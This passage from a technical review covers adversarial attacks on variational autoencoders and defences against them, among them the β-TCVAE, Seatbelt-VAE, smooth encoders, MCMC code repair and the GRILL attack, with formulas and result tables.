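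Willetts and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can miss gaps that line up with the latent axes. If the images filled all four corners equally, the two dimensions would be independent and the penalty would be zero, even though the cross-shaped space between the corners was still empty.

Averaged over the training images, the KL term of a VAE is the sum of three parts:

- the information that the code carries about which image it came from
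- the total correlation
- the divergence of each single dimension from the prior

A β-VAE multiplies all three by β. The β-TCVAE, an existing model that Willetts and colleagues adopted, multiplies only the total correlation, so it doesn't directly penalize the code for carrying information. On CelebA with β = 10, the overall size of the encoder's standard deviations levelled off at one value in the β-VAE but reached higher values in the β-TCVAE. The β-TCVAE's reconstruction quality also fell more slowly as β rose.

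The total correlation depends on the whole dataset, so training has to estimate it from a batch of images. The estimate is biased, and with small batches the β-TCVAE behaves much like a β-VAE. Willetts and colleagues used batches of 1,024.

They ran latent attacks on β-TCVAEs trained on simple shapes, chairs and computer-generated faces. When β was above 1, the attacker's final loss was much higher than on an ordinary VAE, although it often fell again when β became too large. The length of the code made little difference.

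Researchers originally designed the β-TCVAE for disentanglement, which means giving each latent dimension one recognisable meaning, such as the rotation of a face. Willetts and colleagues therefore checked whether disentanglement explained the robustness. Across many models, they found no simple relation between a standard disentanglement score and the attacker's loss. They attribute the robustness to the greater overlap instead, which is consistent with the larger standard deviations, but they did not vary the overlap separately from the penalty.

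### Adding layers of latent variables

The β-TCVAE still lost some reconstruction quality. Hierarchical VAEs usually reconstruct better, so Willetts and colleagues tried the same penalty on a chain of latent layers. In a chain, the top layer $z^L$ determines the distribution of the layer below it, and so on down to $z^1$, from which the decoder produces the picture. The penalty did not bring the improvement seen in single-layer models. Willetts and colleagues suspect that the chain structure was the cause, because the decoder receives only $z^1$ and an attacker therefore needs to control only that layer to control the picture.

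In their own model, the Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder uses every layer:

$$p(x,z^1,\dots,z^L)=p(x|z^1,\dots,z^L)\;p(z^L)\prod_{i=1}^{L-1}p(z^i|z^{i+1}).$$

The total correlation penalty applies to the top layer only. A latent attack now has to match the target in all the layers at once, so the attacker minimises

$$\lambda\|d\|_2+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Delta\big(q(z^i|x+d),\,q(z^i|x_t)\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the target picture. Attacking all the layers worked slightly better than attacking only the top or the bottom one.

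Willetts and colleagues illustrate the result with an attack meant to make a model reconstruct a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman as the magazine editor Anna Wintour. The ordinary VAE's reconstruction looked substantially like Wintour. The β-TCVAE's looked like neither person, and the Seatbelt-VAE's still looked like Jackman. The Seatbelt-VAE also largely resisted attacks meant only to rotate a heart shape, which one might expect to be easier.

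For the main experiment, they drew 10 pairs of images per dataset and tried 50 values of λ, from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{20}$, on each pair, so they ran each attack 500 times on every model. They used three attacks: a latent attack that measures $\Delta$ with the KL divergence, another that uses the Wasserstein distance, and an output attack. At the highest settings of β and depth, the loss of the KL attack was about $10^7$ times as high as without them, but the negative log likelihood of the target picture, given the attacked code, only doubled.

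The second figure is more informative about the pictures. The decoder's noise was fixed, so a doubled negative log likelihood means at most a doubling of the squared pixel distance between reconstruction and target. The KL divergence can grow far more without any visible effect. For example, when both standard deviations shrink from 0.1 to 0.001, the same gap between two means adds 10,000 times as much to the divergence. The divergence also differs between models before any attack begins, because at zero distortion the loss is the divergence between the codes of the two original pictures.

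Part of the increase may come from failed searches, as with the latent attack on DRAW. At the smallest λ, distortion is barely penalised, so a working search should reach a low loss on any model. Yet in Willetts and colleagues' Seatbelt-VAE examples, the optimiser stayed close to the original picture at every value of λ. They read this as a sign of robustness, but on DRAW an output attack succeeded even though the latent attack had stalled.

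They checked whether the β-TCVAE resisted attacks only because it reconstructed everything badly. With latent attacks, increasing β raised the distance to the target faster than it raised the model's ordinary error in reconstructing the target. This pattern was much less clear with output attacks.

### Classifiers on attacked codes

Willetts and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the latent codes. The attacker picked a target picture with a different label and ran the latent attack with λ = 1. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy before and after the attack.

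| Model | SVHN, before | SVHN, after | CIFAR10, before | CIFAR10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

On SVHN, the Seatbelt-VAE did best both with and without an attack. On CIFAR10, it lost the least under attack, but its score without an attack was 9 points below the ordinary VAE's. Classifiers trained on the reconstructions gave the same ranking under attack.

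This is more informative than the attacker's loss, since labels mean the same thing for every model. The attack wasn't equally strong against each model, though, because λ = 1 penalizes distortion without capping it. The attacker also targeted a latent code rather than a wrong label. When Kos and colleagues attacked a classifier directly through its encoder, they got the label they wanted nearly every time.

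### Training on pictures close to the data

In the two-pixel model, the weight $k$ stayed at its initial value because no training image had anything in the second pixel. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, found the same problem in a toy VAE made of probability tables. Each possible observation had its own encoder settings, and those for observations missing from the training data kept their initial values. The decoder was smooth nevertheless, so they warned that good samples from a VAE are little evidence that its encoder is robust.

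Their remedy, the smooth encoder, gives the encoder more pictures to learn from. For each training image, a PGD search finds a nearby picture whose encoder distribution is as far as possible from the image's own. Training then adds a penalty on the distance between the two distributions. For Gaussians with independent dimensions, the squared Wasserstein distance is

$$\sum_j\big[(\mu_j-\mu_j')^2+(\sigma_j-\sigma_j')^2\big],$$

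and Cemgil and colleagues use a version of it with an extra entropy term. The decoder never has to rebuild the altered picture, so its own training objective stays the same.

*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) describes a similar method that uses the KL divergence in place of the Wasserstein distance. This choice matters because an encoder can shrink the KL divergence just by adding noise, while the Wasserstein distance stays the same if both standard deviations increase by the same amount. Unlike β-VAEs, which give the ordinary KL term a large weight, this method keeps that weight small because the term might make the codes less expressive.

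### Encoding a reconstruction back to the same code

Searching for the worst nearby picture at every training step is slow. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) avoided this search in a second paper, *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*. They noticed that if you repeatedly encode and decode a digit with an ordinary VAE, the output gradually drifts to different pictures, because the encoder doesn't reliably recover the code the decoder used to make a picture.

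The autoencoding VAE adds this requirement to the training loss. The model encodes a training image as $z$, decodes $z$ into a new picture and encodes that picture as $z'$. The loss then treats $z'$ as a draw from a Gaussian with mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$ in each dimension. With $\rho=0.975$, the value used for coloured digits, $z'$ should usually lie within about 0.22 of $0.975z$ in each dimension. A further term keeps the encoder's variance for the new picture from becoming too small.

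In the two-pixel model, the decoder always returns a 0 in the second pixel. Re-encoding its exact output therefore gives back $z$ for any $k$, so the new requirement has no effect on $k$. If the decoded picture includes the decoder's pixel noise, as it does in the derivation of the method, the second pixel varies and training pushes $k$ towards zero.

In both papers, Cemgil and colleagues froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on its mean codes, and attacked the classifier. The table shows the percentage of coloured MNIST digits that kept their label under attack, and the training time as a multiple of the ordinary VAE's. The budgets limit how much each pixel can change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

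| Encoder | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 4 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 1.5 |
| VAE retrained on its own samples | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 1.5 |

The smooth encoder lost its protection soon after the attack exceeded the budget used in training. The autoencoding VAE had no such budget, and its robustness declined more gradually. For the last row, Cemgil and colleagues took a trained VAE, froze its decoder and retrained the encoder only on images that the decoder generated.

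On CelebA, they trained classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about each face. The next table gives some of the results with a budget of 0.1.

| Question | VAE | Smooth encoder | Autoencoding VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald? | 0.0 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| Necklace? | 0.0 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
| Eyeglasses? | 0.0 | 33.0 | 68.9 |
| Smiling? | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Lipstick? | 0.0 | 0.6 | 7.3 |

The ordinary VAE scored zero on all 17 questions in the first paper, so the improvement is large, but the high scores are mostly for rare features. Only about 2% of the faces are bald, so a classifier that always output "no" would score about 98%, and no attack could change its output. A linear classifier for a rare feature outputs "no" for most codes, and an attacker has to move the code a long way to get a "yes". Both methods failed almost completely on smiling, because about half of the people smile and the border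 between "yes" and "no" runs through the middle of the data.

Some of the attacks that succeeded against the smooth encoder looked different from those on the ordinary VAE. In one example, the attacker wanted the classifier to detect a moustache, and the distortion added a visible beard to the face. The attack on the ordinary VAE used a pattern with no visible structure. The smooth encoder was arguably working properly when it reacted to the beard.

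Neither paper measured how well an attacker could still steer a reconstruction towards a chosen picture, since the attacks only aimed for wrong labels.

### Latent distances against reconstructions

In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) compared the images as well as their latent representations. They trained β-VAEs on Fashion-MNIST with β up to 10 and ran targeted latent attacks with a fixed budget. The encoder became more robust as β rose, judged by distances in the latent space. But the reconstructions of the attacked images still resembled the target more than the original, and the distorted inputs stayed as close to the originals as they were at lower β. The attacker's loss in Willetts and colleagues' experiments is also mostly a latent distance, so it too could rise while the attack still worked.

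Kuzina and colleagues then attacked NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE, using the official model for CelebA. They matched the target only in the top few groups of latent variables, which hold the large-scale structure of the face. The table gives similarities, where 1 means identical.

| Groups attacked | Distorted input and original | Reconstruction and original's reconstruction | Reconstruction and target's reconstruction |
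|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

With one, two or four groups, the reconstruction ended up closer to the target than to the original. It reproduced the direction of the target's face, the hairstyle and the smile, but was far from a perfect copy. The distorted inputs were almost identical to the originals, whereas Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues had found no good attack on their older models that didn't obviously distort the input.

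This doesn't contradict Willetts and colleagues, who also found that extra layers alone didn't protect hierarchical models, since NVAE has no penalty on total correlation. However, their attacks worked slightly better when they targeted every layer, while Kuzina and colleagues did best attacking two groups and clearly worse attacking eight. Perhaps an attacker who also tries to match the fine detail of the target face has less of the perturbation budget left for its overall shape. If so, the attack on the Seatbelt-VAE may not have been the most effective available.

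Kuzina and colleagues also scored how well the whole NVAE explains a picture when it may use the encoder for only some of the groups. The attacked photographs always scored worse than real ones. So even when the encoder returned the wrong code, the rest of the model still contained evidence of a problem.

### Repairing a code after the attack

A year later, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, used that evidence to correct the code. Given a picture $x$, the decoder and the prior together define how probable each code is:

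$$p(z|x)\propto p(x|z)\,p(z).$$

The encoder only approximates the true posterior, which should still give higher probability to codes for a 7 when the input is a distorted 7. The repair starts from the encoder's wrong code and moves it towards codes that are more probable under the true posterior.

In an example with invented numbers, the code of the 2 decodes to a picture whose squared distance from the distorted 7 is 80. The proper code of the 7 gives a squared distance of 10, most of it due to the distortion. If the decoder's noise has a variance of one half, and both codes are equally probable under the prior, the true posterior density is $e^{70}$ times as high at the 7's code as at the 2's code.

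The repair uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution. It treats the code as the position of a ball on a surface whose height is

$$U(z)=-\log p(x_a|z)-\log p(z),$$

where $x_a$ is the attacked picture. Probable codes lie in the valleys. The procedure has five steps:

1. Encode the attacked picture and draw a code $z$.
2. Give the ball a random push $m$, drawn from a standard Gaussian with one number per latent dimension.
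3. Let it roll for a fixed number of small steps. In each one, the slope of $U$ changes $m$, and $m$ moves the code.
4. Compare the total energy $U(z)+\tfrac12\|m\|^2$ before and after. If it fell, keep the new code. If it rose by $h$, keep the new code with probability $e^{-h}$ and otherwise return to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often hundreds of times, and decode the final code.

In the two-pixel model the repair works for every value of $k$. The decoder returns $(z,0)$, so an attacker's change to $x_2$ adds the same error whatever the code is. The true posterior therefore depends only on $x_1$, and the repaired code ends up close to $x_1$ even if the encoder had moved it far away. The repair can't undo a change that the decoder can reproduce, such as a change to $x_1$, because a different code then fits the attacked picture better.

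### Why the repair should help

Kuzina and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Let $q_t(z|x_a)$ be the distribution of the code after $t$ rounds of repair. Its total variation distance from the encoder distribution of the clean picture, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, is at most

$$\mathrm{TV}\big[q_t(z|x_a),\,p(z|x_a)\big]+\sqrt{\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x_a)\big)}+\sqrt{\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)}.$$

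The first term shrinks to zero as the repair runs longer. The second measures how much the attack changes the true posterior, and Kuzina and colleagues prove that it becomes small for very small distortions. The third is the encoder's ordinary error on the clean picture. It does not depend on the attack, and a more flexible encoder would reduce it.

This explains the mechanism but guarantees little in practice. The result about the second term holds only as the distortion approaches zero, but the experiments allowed changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once either KL divergence reaches 2 nats. The number of rounds needed is also unknown, and a ball that starts in the valley of the 2 may have to cross a high ridge to reach the valley of the 7.

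The team tested the idea on MNIST by comparing how probable the clean and attacked codes were, given the undistorted image. The attacked codes were much less probable. The repair made them more probable, but still less so than the clean codes.

### What the repair achieved, and its cost

The attacker in the main experiments had access to the encoder but did not plan for the repair. For each of 50 pictures, Kuzina and colleagues ran 10 untargeted latent attacks and measured how similar the attacked picture's reconstruction was to the clean picture's. For the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, they used the most robust of three settings of β.

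| Data and budget per pixel | VAE | VAE with repair | β-VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Coloured MNIST, 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Coloured MNIST, 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The repair helped in every row, a lot on digits but only slightly on clothes. The β-TCVAE beat the ordinary VAE on digits at the larger budget but was no better at the smaller one, and it did worse on clothes. This weakens the case for penalising total correlation in single-layer models, though Willetts and colleagues used other datasets and targeted attacks. Neither paper by Kuzina and colleagues tested a Seatbelt-VAE.

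On NVAE, the repair made reconstructions more similar to the originals for both MNIST and CelebA, at every budget and number of groups tested.

Results for classification were weaker. At a budget of 0.1, the repair raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 8% to 25% on MNIST and from 0% to 14% on Fashion-MNIST. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy from 90% to 76% on MNIST, from 78% to 56% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 100% to 42% on coloured digits. Kuzina and colleagues' claim that the repair does not reduce performance on clean inputs holds only for reconstructions, which became more accurate. The classifier was trained on the encoder's mean codes, and the repair moves codes away from those means. Training the classifier on repaired codes might recover some of the lost accuracy.

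For coloured digits at a budget of 0.1, the classifier got 16% right after the repair, compared with the 88% that Cemgil and colleagues reported for the autoencoding VAE. Kuzina and colleagues took the 88% from the earlier paper rather than retraining the model. They also suspected a mistake in the reconstruction scores published for the smooth encoders and the autoencoding VAE, which were several times worse than those of their own VAEs, and contacted the researchers about it. Their doubt does not extend to the classification accuracy, but it makes it hard to say how much those methods reduce reconstruction quality.

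The repair works with any trained VAE and needs no retraining, but it adds computation at each use because every small step requires a pass through the decoder and a gradient calculation. Kuzina and colleagues tried 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. More rounds gave better protection but took longer, up to roughly a tenth of a second on small digit images.

### Recent repairs to a pretrained encoder

Many VAEs are now part of a larger image generator, which limits how much anyone can change them. Stable Diffusion, for example, generates images as latent codes, so an encoder that arranged the codes differently would not work with the rest of the system. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore retrains only the encoder and keeps the decoder frozen.

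At each training step, a PGD search with 10 steps looks for the distortion that damages the reconstruction most, with a cap of 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. The encoder then learns to produce a code from which the old decoder rebuilds the clean picture. A second term keeps the codes of clean pictures close to the ones that the original encoder gave them:

$$\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{orig}}\|_2^2+\|\log\sigma^2-\log\sigma_{\mathrm{orig}}^2\|_2^2.$$

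The procedure took 5,000 steps with 20 pictures each. Lee and colleagues present it as the first adversarial training designed for VAEs, but the smooth encoder of 2020 also trained on the worst distortions a PGD search could find. The main difference is that the smooth encoder compares codes, while the newer method compares reconstructions.

Lee and colleagues report that making the encoder more robust did not reduce reconstruction quality on clean photographs. On ImageNet, the usual measure of pixel accuracy rose from 23.5 decibels with the original encoder to 24.5 with the robust one. A measure of how realistic the reconstructions look as a set also improved, but perceived similarity to the original photographs got slightly worse. They did not compare the robust encoder with one given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures, so the extra training may account for some of the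 gain.

The weight on the second term controls a trade-off between accuracy under attack and realism on clean pictures. With a weight of 0.1, reconstructions from attacked pictures had an accuracy of 21.8 decibels, and with 0.001 they reached 28.4, compared with 19.7 for the original encoder. Removing the term made reconstructions of clean pictures look much less realistic. Lee and colleagues settled on 0.01.

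The attacks came from PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, tools that add faint distortions to a picture so that image generators can't easily edit or imitate it. The new encoder rebuilt these pictures well, while the original rebuilt them poorly. But both encoders received the same pictures, and the tools had not adapted the distortions to the new encoder. The test therefore shows that the new encoder resists existing distortions, but not whether it would resist an attack designed for it.

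*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) describes a simpler way to retrain an encoder, without adversarial search. The new encoder receives photographs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each pixel and learns to output the codes that the original encoder gives the clean versions. The same kind of training pushes $k$ towards zero in the two-pixel model. When a protective distortion fails against the retrained encoder, the paper interprets this to mean that the distortion is closely tied to one particular encoder. The results of Lee and colleagues could have the same explanation.

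The noise-trained encoder may be easier to fool when an attacker targets the retrained encoder itself. When Cemgil and colleagues replaced the adversarial search in their smooth encoder with random changes, robustness improved only a little. CIVET's bound covers attackers who know the new model, but CIVET trains the encoder and decoder together, so a CIVET-trained encoder can't simply replace the one in a finished image generator.

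## Re-testing robust-looking autoencoders with stronger attacks

Apart from mathematical guarantees, the evidence that an autoencoder resists attacks is that a search found no harmful distortion. This may be because none exists within the budget or because the search was poor, and the robustness score looks the same either way. DRAW, for example, scored 95 under a latent attack but only 47 under an output attack.

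Most attackers follow the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. The gradient can be useless even when harmful distortions exist. If a model rounds every pixel to black or white before encoding it, raising a pixel from 0.45 to 0.46 changes nothing. The gradient is therefore zero and a gradient search has no direction to follow, even though raising the same pixel to 0.51 would turn it white.

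### Hidden gradients in classifiers

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for classifiers that a machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradients that attackers could not use, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. When a defence contained a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, they ran the step as usual but used a smooth substitute to compute the gradient, a technique they named BPDA. For defences that relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

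They also listed warning signs, such as when an attacker who can't see the model does better than one who can, or when the attack sometimes fails even with unlimited distortion. Autoencoder researchers had seen something close to the second sign with DRAW and the Seatbelt-VAE, where latent attacks failed although they penalized distortion little or not at all. But the absence of such signs proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list doesn't cover every case of hidden gradients, although many researchers had come to treat it as a sufficient test.

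### How a layer can weaken the gradient

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues argue in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that ordinary autoencoders can hide their gradients by accident. An attacker computes the gradient backwards, from the output to the pixels. At a layer with weight matrix $W$, this means multiplying by the transpose:

$$g_{\mathrm{in}}=W^{T}g_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

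The singular values of $W$ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions, and they do the same to the gradient on its way back. The condition number compares the largest with the smallest:

$$\kappa(W)=\frac{\sigma_{\max}(W)}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}.$$

If the singular values are 10 and 0.001, the condition number is 10,000, and any part of the gradient that lies along the weak direction comes out a thousand times smaller. After two such layers with their weak directions lined up, it is a million times smaller. A layer with a large condition number is ill-conditioned. (If $W$ erases a direction completely, the condition number is infinite. That is true of every layer that outputs fewer numbers than it receives.)

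Near-zero singular values hinder the attacker by weakening the gradient, and the condition number is only a rough guide to this effect. A layer that shrinks every direction by a factor of 1,000 has a condition number of 1 but weakens the gradient just as much.

If every layer were linear, a small gradient in one direction would correctly mean that the output hardly depends on that direction. With nonlinear layers, a direction can have little effect at first and a large effect further out. Say, for example, that a distortion of length $d$ moves the output by $0.5d$ in direction A and by $0.001d+100d^3$ in direction B. At the start, the gradient is 500 times as large in direction A as in direction B. But with a budget of 0.1, A moves the output by 0.05 and B moves it by about 0.1.

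The size of the gradient may also matter less than it seems. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran all their attacks with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Shrinking the whole gradient by the same factor would therefore barely change the search, unless the gradient became so small that rounding errors or the constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero had a large effect. Uneven shrinking does more harm because it changes the direction of the search.

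### Multiplying the distortions

The team's attack, GRILL, measures the damage at every layer and not only at the end. Let $\delta_k$ be the distance between the attacked and the original picture's activations after layer $k$, and $\delta^*$ the distance between the two reconstructions. For a network with $n$ layers, the attacker maximises

$$\delta^*\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\delta_k$$

within the perturbation budget. The gradient of this product has two parts:

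$$\Big(\sum_k\delta_k\Big)\nabla\delta^*+\delta^*\sum_k\nabla\delta_k.$$

If the later layers weaken $\nabla\delta^*$, the attacker can still use the gradients from earlier layers, which have passed through fewer weak directions.

A plain sum, $\delta^*+\sum_k\delta_k$, would also include those earlier gradients, but it can give the reconstruction much less weight. Suppose the distortions at the intermediate layers add up to 100 and their gradient has length 10, while the reconstruction has moved by 0.01 and its gradient has length 0.001. In the sum, the reconstruction contributes 0.001 against 10, so it barely affects the search. In the product, the reconstruction contributes 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 and the intermediate layers contribute 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. These contributions are equal because both quantities grow at the same relative rate, 10% per unit step. Maximising the product favours relative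 growth, so the difference in scale between the two doesn't matter.

This advantage disappears if $\nabla\delta^*$ is exactly zero. Then only the intermediate gradients remain, and they point in the same direction as they would in a plain sum. The factor $\delta^*$ changes their length, but Adam largely cancels that change.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested the role of $\delta^*$ by removing it, which left only the sum of the intermediate distortions. The attack became weaker on both models they tried. This shows that including $\delta^*$ helps, but not that multiplying by it works better than adding it.

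They also plotted the gradients during the attacks. The older attacks' gradients clustered sharply around zero, while GRILL's spread more widely. The wider spread alone is weak evidence, since multiplying any loss by 1,000 would widen the plot without improving the attack. But GRILL's gradients were also less sharply peaked relative to their spread, which a change of scale can't explain.

### What GRILL found on five models

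The team tested a β-VAE, a β-TCVAE, the hierarchical NVAE, a masked autoencoder and a diffusion autoencoder, whose decoder builds the picture by gradually removing noise. They found near-zero singular values in the weights of many NVAE layers and of the diffusion autoencoder's last encoder layer. The other three models had no extremely small singular values.

In the main experiment, they looked for a universal distortion, a single pattern that damages every picture it is added to. They measured the damage as the Euclidean distance between reconstructions, over 2,000 pictures for each attack. The table shows how much more damage GRILL did than the best of the older attacks. For example, a gain of 50% means that GRILL moved the reconstructions by 30 units if the older attack moved them by 20. The last column is for models with the Monte Carlo repair from Kuzina and colleagues.

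| Model | Ill-conditioning | Budget per pixel | Gain, no defence | Gain against the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Severe, in many layers | 0.025–0.05 | 38–57% | Up to 102% |
| Diffusion autoencoder | Severe, in one layer | 0.21–0.30 | 14–16% | Up to 15% |
| β-TCVAE | Mild | 0.04–0.07 | Up to 13% | Up to 35% |
| β-VAE | Mild | 0.04–0.07 | About none | Up to 78% |
| Masked autoencoder | Mild | 0.05–0.09 | About none | None |

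Without a defence, GRILL's gains follow the conditioning of the layers fairly well. NVAE also gave the clearest results in two further tests, where the attack grew stronger as the team included more layers and when they gave less weight to the ill-conditioned ones. The β-TCVAE fits the link with conditioning less well, because GRILL helped there although the layers were only mildly ill-conditioned. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues take this to mean that GRILL has some benefit beyond restoring weak gradients.

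GRILL's two largest gains, on NVAE and the diffusion autoencoder, are harder to interpret because the only older attacks the team tried on these models were latent attacks. Running the decoders took a lot of compute, so the team attacked only the encoders, presumably with the encoder's output in place of the reconstruction in $\delta^*$. An output attack might have done better than the latent attacks, as it did on DRAW. GRILL beat the latent attacks with about the same compute per step, but nobody has shown that it would beat a full output attack on these models.

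The percentages also come only from universal distortions, which are usually less damaging than distortions made for one picture, such as those Kuzina and colleagues used on NVAE in 2021. For attacks on single pictures, the GRILL paper gives examples from NVAE and the diffusion autoencoder instead of averages. In these examples, GRILL visibly spoiled reconstructions that the older attacks often left almost unchanged.

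### Attacking the Monte Carlo repair

Kuzina and colleagues mostly tested their repair, which moves an attacked code towards codes that better explain the picture, against attackers who ignored it. They considered that reasonable because the repair needs the decoder, which an attacker may not have. But they also ran an adaptive attack on MNIST, in which the attacker knows about the repair and maximises

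$$\|\tilde z_a-\tilde z\|^2,$$

where $\tilde z_a$ and $\tilde z$ are the repaired codes of the attacked and the original picture.

This attack failed. The two reconstructions remained about as similar to each other as the two inputs were. At small budgets, the attacked digit was almost indistinguishable from the original. At large budgets, the search changed the digit, for example from a 4 to a 9, and the model then reconstructed the new digit. The gradient must have carried some information, or the search could not have turned a 4 into a 9.

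Kuzina and colleagues thought the randomness of the repair made the attack harder, since every step of the search faced a new random path. Athalye and colleagues recommend averaging the gradient over many runs in this situation. A defence that is hard to attack only because each gradient is noisy may fail once the attacker averages. The search was also short, with a standard setting of 50 steps in the main experiments, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. Kuzina and colleagues left stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

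GRILL is such an attack. The attacker includes the repair in the model and maximises the damage to the final output. The older attack in this comparison also took the repair into account, so GRILL's gains in the table come from a better search, not extra knowledge. These gains don't follow the models' conditioning, because they were far larger on the β-VAE than on the diffusion autoencoder. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that the repair, which works on the latent code, mainly blocks attacks that act there, while GRILL still gets a signal from earlier layers. They attribute the lack of a gain on the masked autoencoder to the repair being less effective on its deterministic code.

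The repair reduced overall distortion even under GRILL. A 102% gain over an attack that the repair had mostly suppressed can also be small in absolute terms.

### Which earlier results this puts in doubt

The Monte Carlo repair loses the most, because a better search does more damage than its designers' own adaptive test suggested.

The results for the Seatbelt-VAE are also less certain, although nobody has tried GRILL on it, because it is a hierarchical model like NVAE and most of the evidence for it comes from latent attacks that may have stalled. GRILL's gain of up to 13% on the β-TCVAE is a modest correction. GRILL had no gain on the undefended β-VAE, so it gives no new reason to doubt the finding that a larger β helps.

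GRILL does not weaken the guarantees of Barrett et al., CIVET and center smoothing, because those guarantees cover any distortion GRILL might find. But a stronger attack could shrink the margins that Barrett et al. and Camuto et al. estimated by attacking their models.

GRILL is an untargeted, white-box attack, so its results provide little evidence about whether an attacker can choose the output or harm a system whose weights are secret. Its designers limit it to continuous codes, which excludes models that round their codes to entries in a fixed list.

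### Image codecs with misleading gradients

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer case of hidden gradients in autoencoders built for image compression. They passed ImageNet photographs through a VAE-based codec before giving them to a classifier, hoping that compression would remove an attacker's distortion. The attacker took 10 steps and could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255.

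The table shows the percentage of photographs the classifier labelled correctly. The attacker either used the codec's true gradient, treated the codec as if it returned its input unchanged, or used the gradient of a second network trained to imitate the codec. CRDR is a codec with an adjustable setting for how realistic its reconstructions look.

| Codec | No attack | True gradient | Unchanged input | Imitation network |
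|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

The Hyperprior codec seems immune when the attack uses its true gradient, but when the attack uses the imitation network instead, the classifier gets almost everything wrong. Räber and colleagues also replaced the Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers and the attack did no worse, so the true gradient had contained essentially no useful information for the attacker.

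For CRDR, attacks using the true gradient worked better than those using either substitute, which is evidence that the codec's robustness is partly real. Räber and colleagues credit realism, because a codec that fills in plausible detail may cover up the distortion and keep the picture within the range of images the classifier was trained on. But 10 attack steps were too few. With 400 steps, accuracy fell from 36% to 19% at the high-realism setting and from 16% to 8% at the low-realism setting. The high-realism setting still kept a larger share of its unattacked accuracy, 31% compared with 17%.

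These scores measure the classifier's labels, not the reconstructions themselves. When the attacker instead tried to make the realistic CRDR's output differ as much as possible from its input, the classifier still labelled 56% of the photographs correctly. As in the experiments of Kos and colleagues, damaging a reconstruction does not necessarily change its label.

A substitute gradient can mislead researchers too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) looks at purifiers, which clean a picture before it is classified. Computing the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged works well against simple filters, but much less well against purifiers based on diffusion models, which noticeably alter even clean pictures. The attack may therefore fail because the substitute is a poor match. Researchers overestimated the robustness of such purifiers at first,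 according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). One had a reported accuracy under attack of about 71% on CIFAR-10, but later tests showed smaller gains.

### Autoencoders with discrete codes

A discrete image tokenizer is an autoencoder that replaces each part of its latent code with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. Small changes to the code usually don't change which entry is nearest, so the true gradient through this step is zero, as in the rounded-pixel example.

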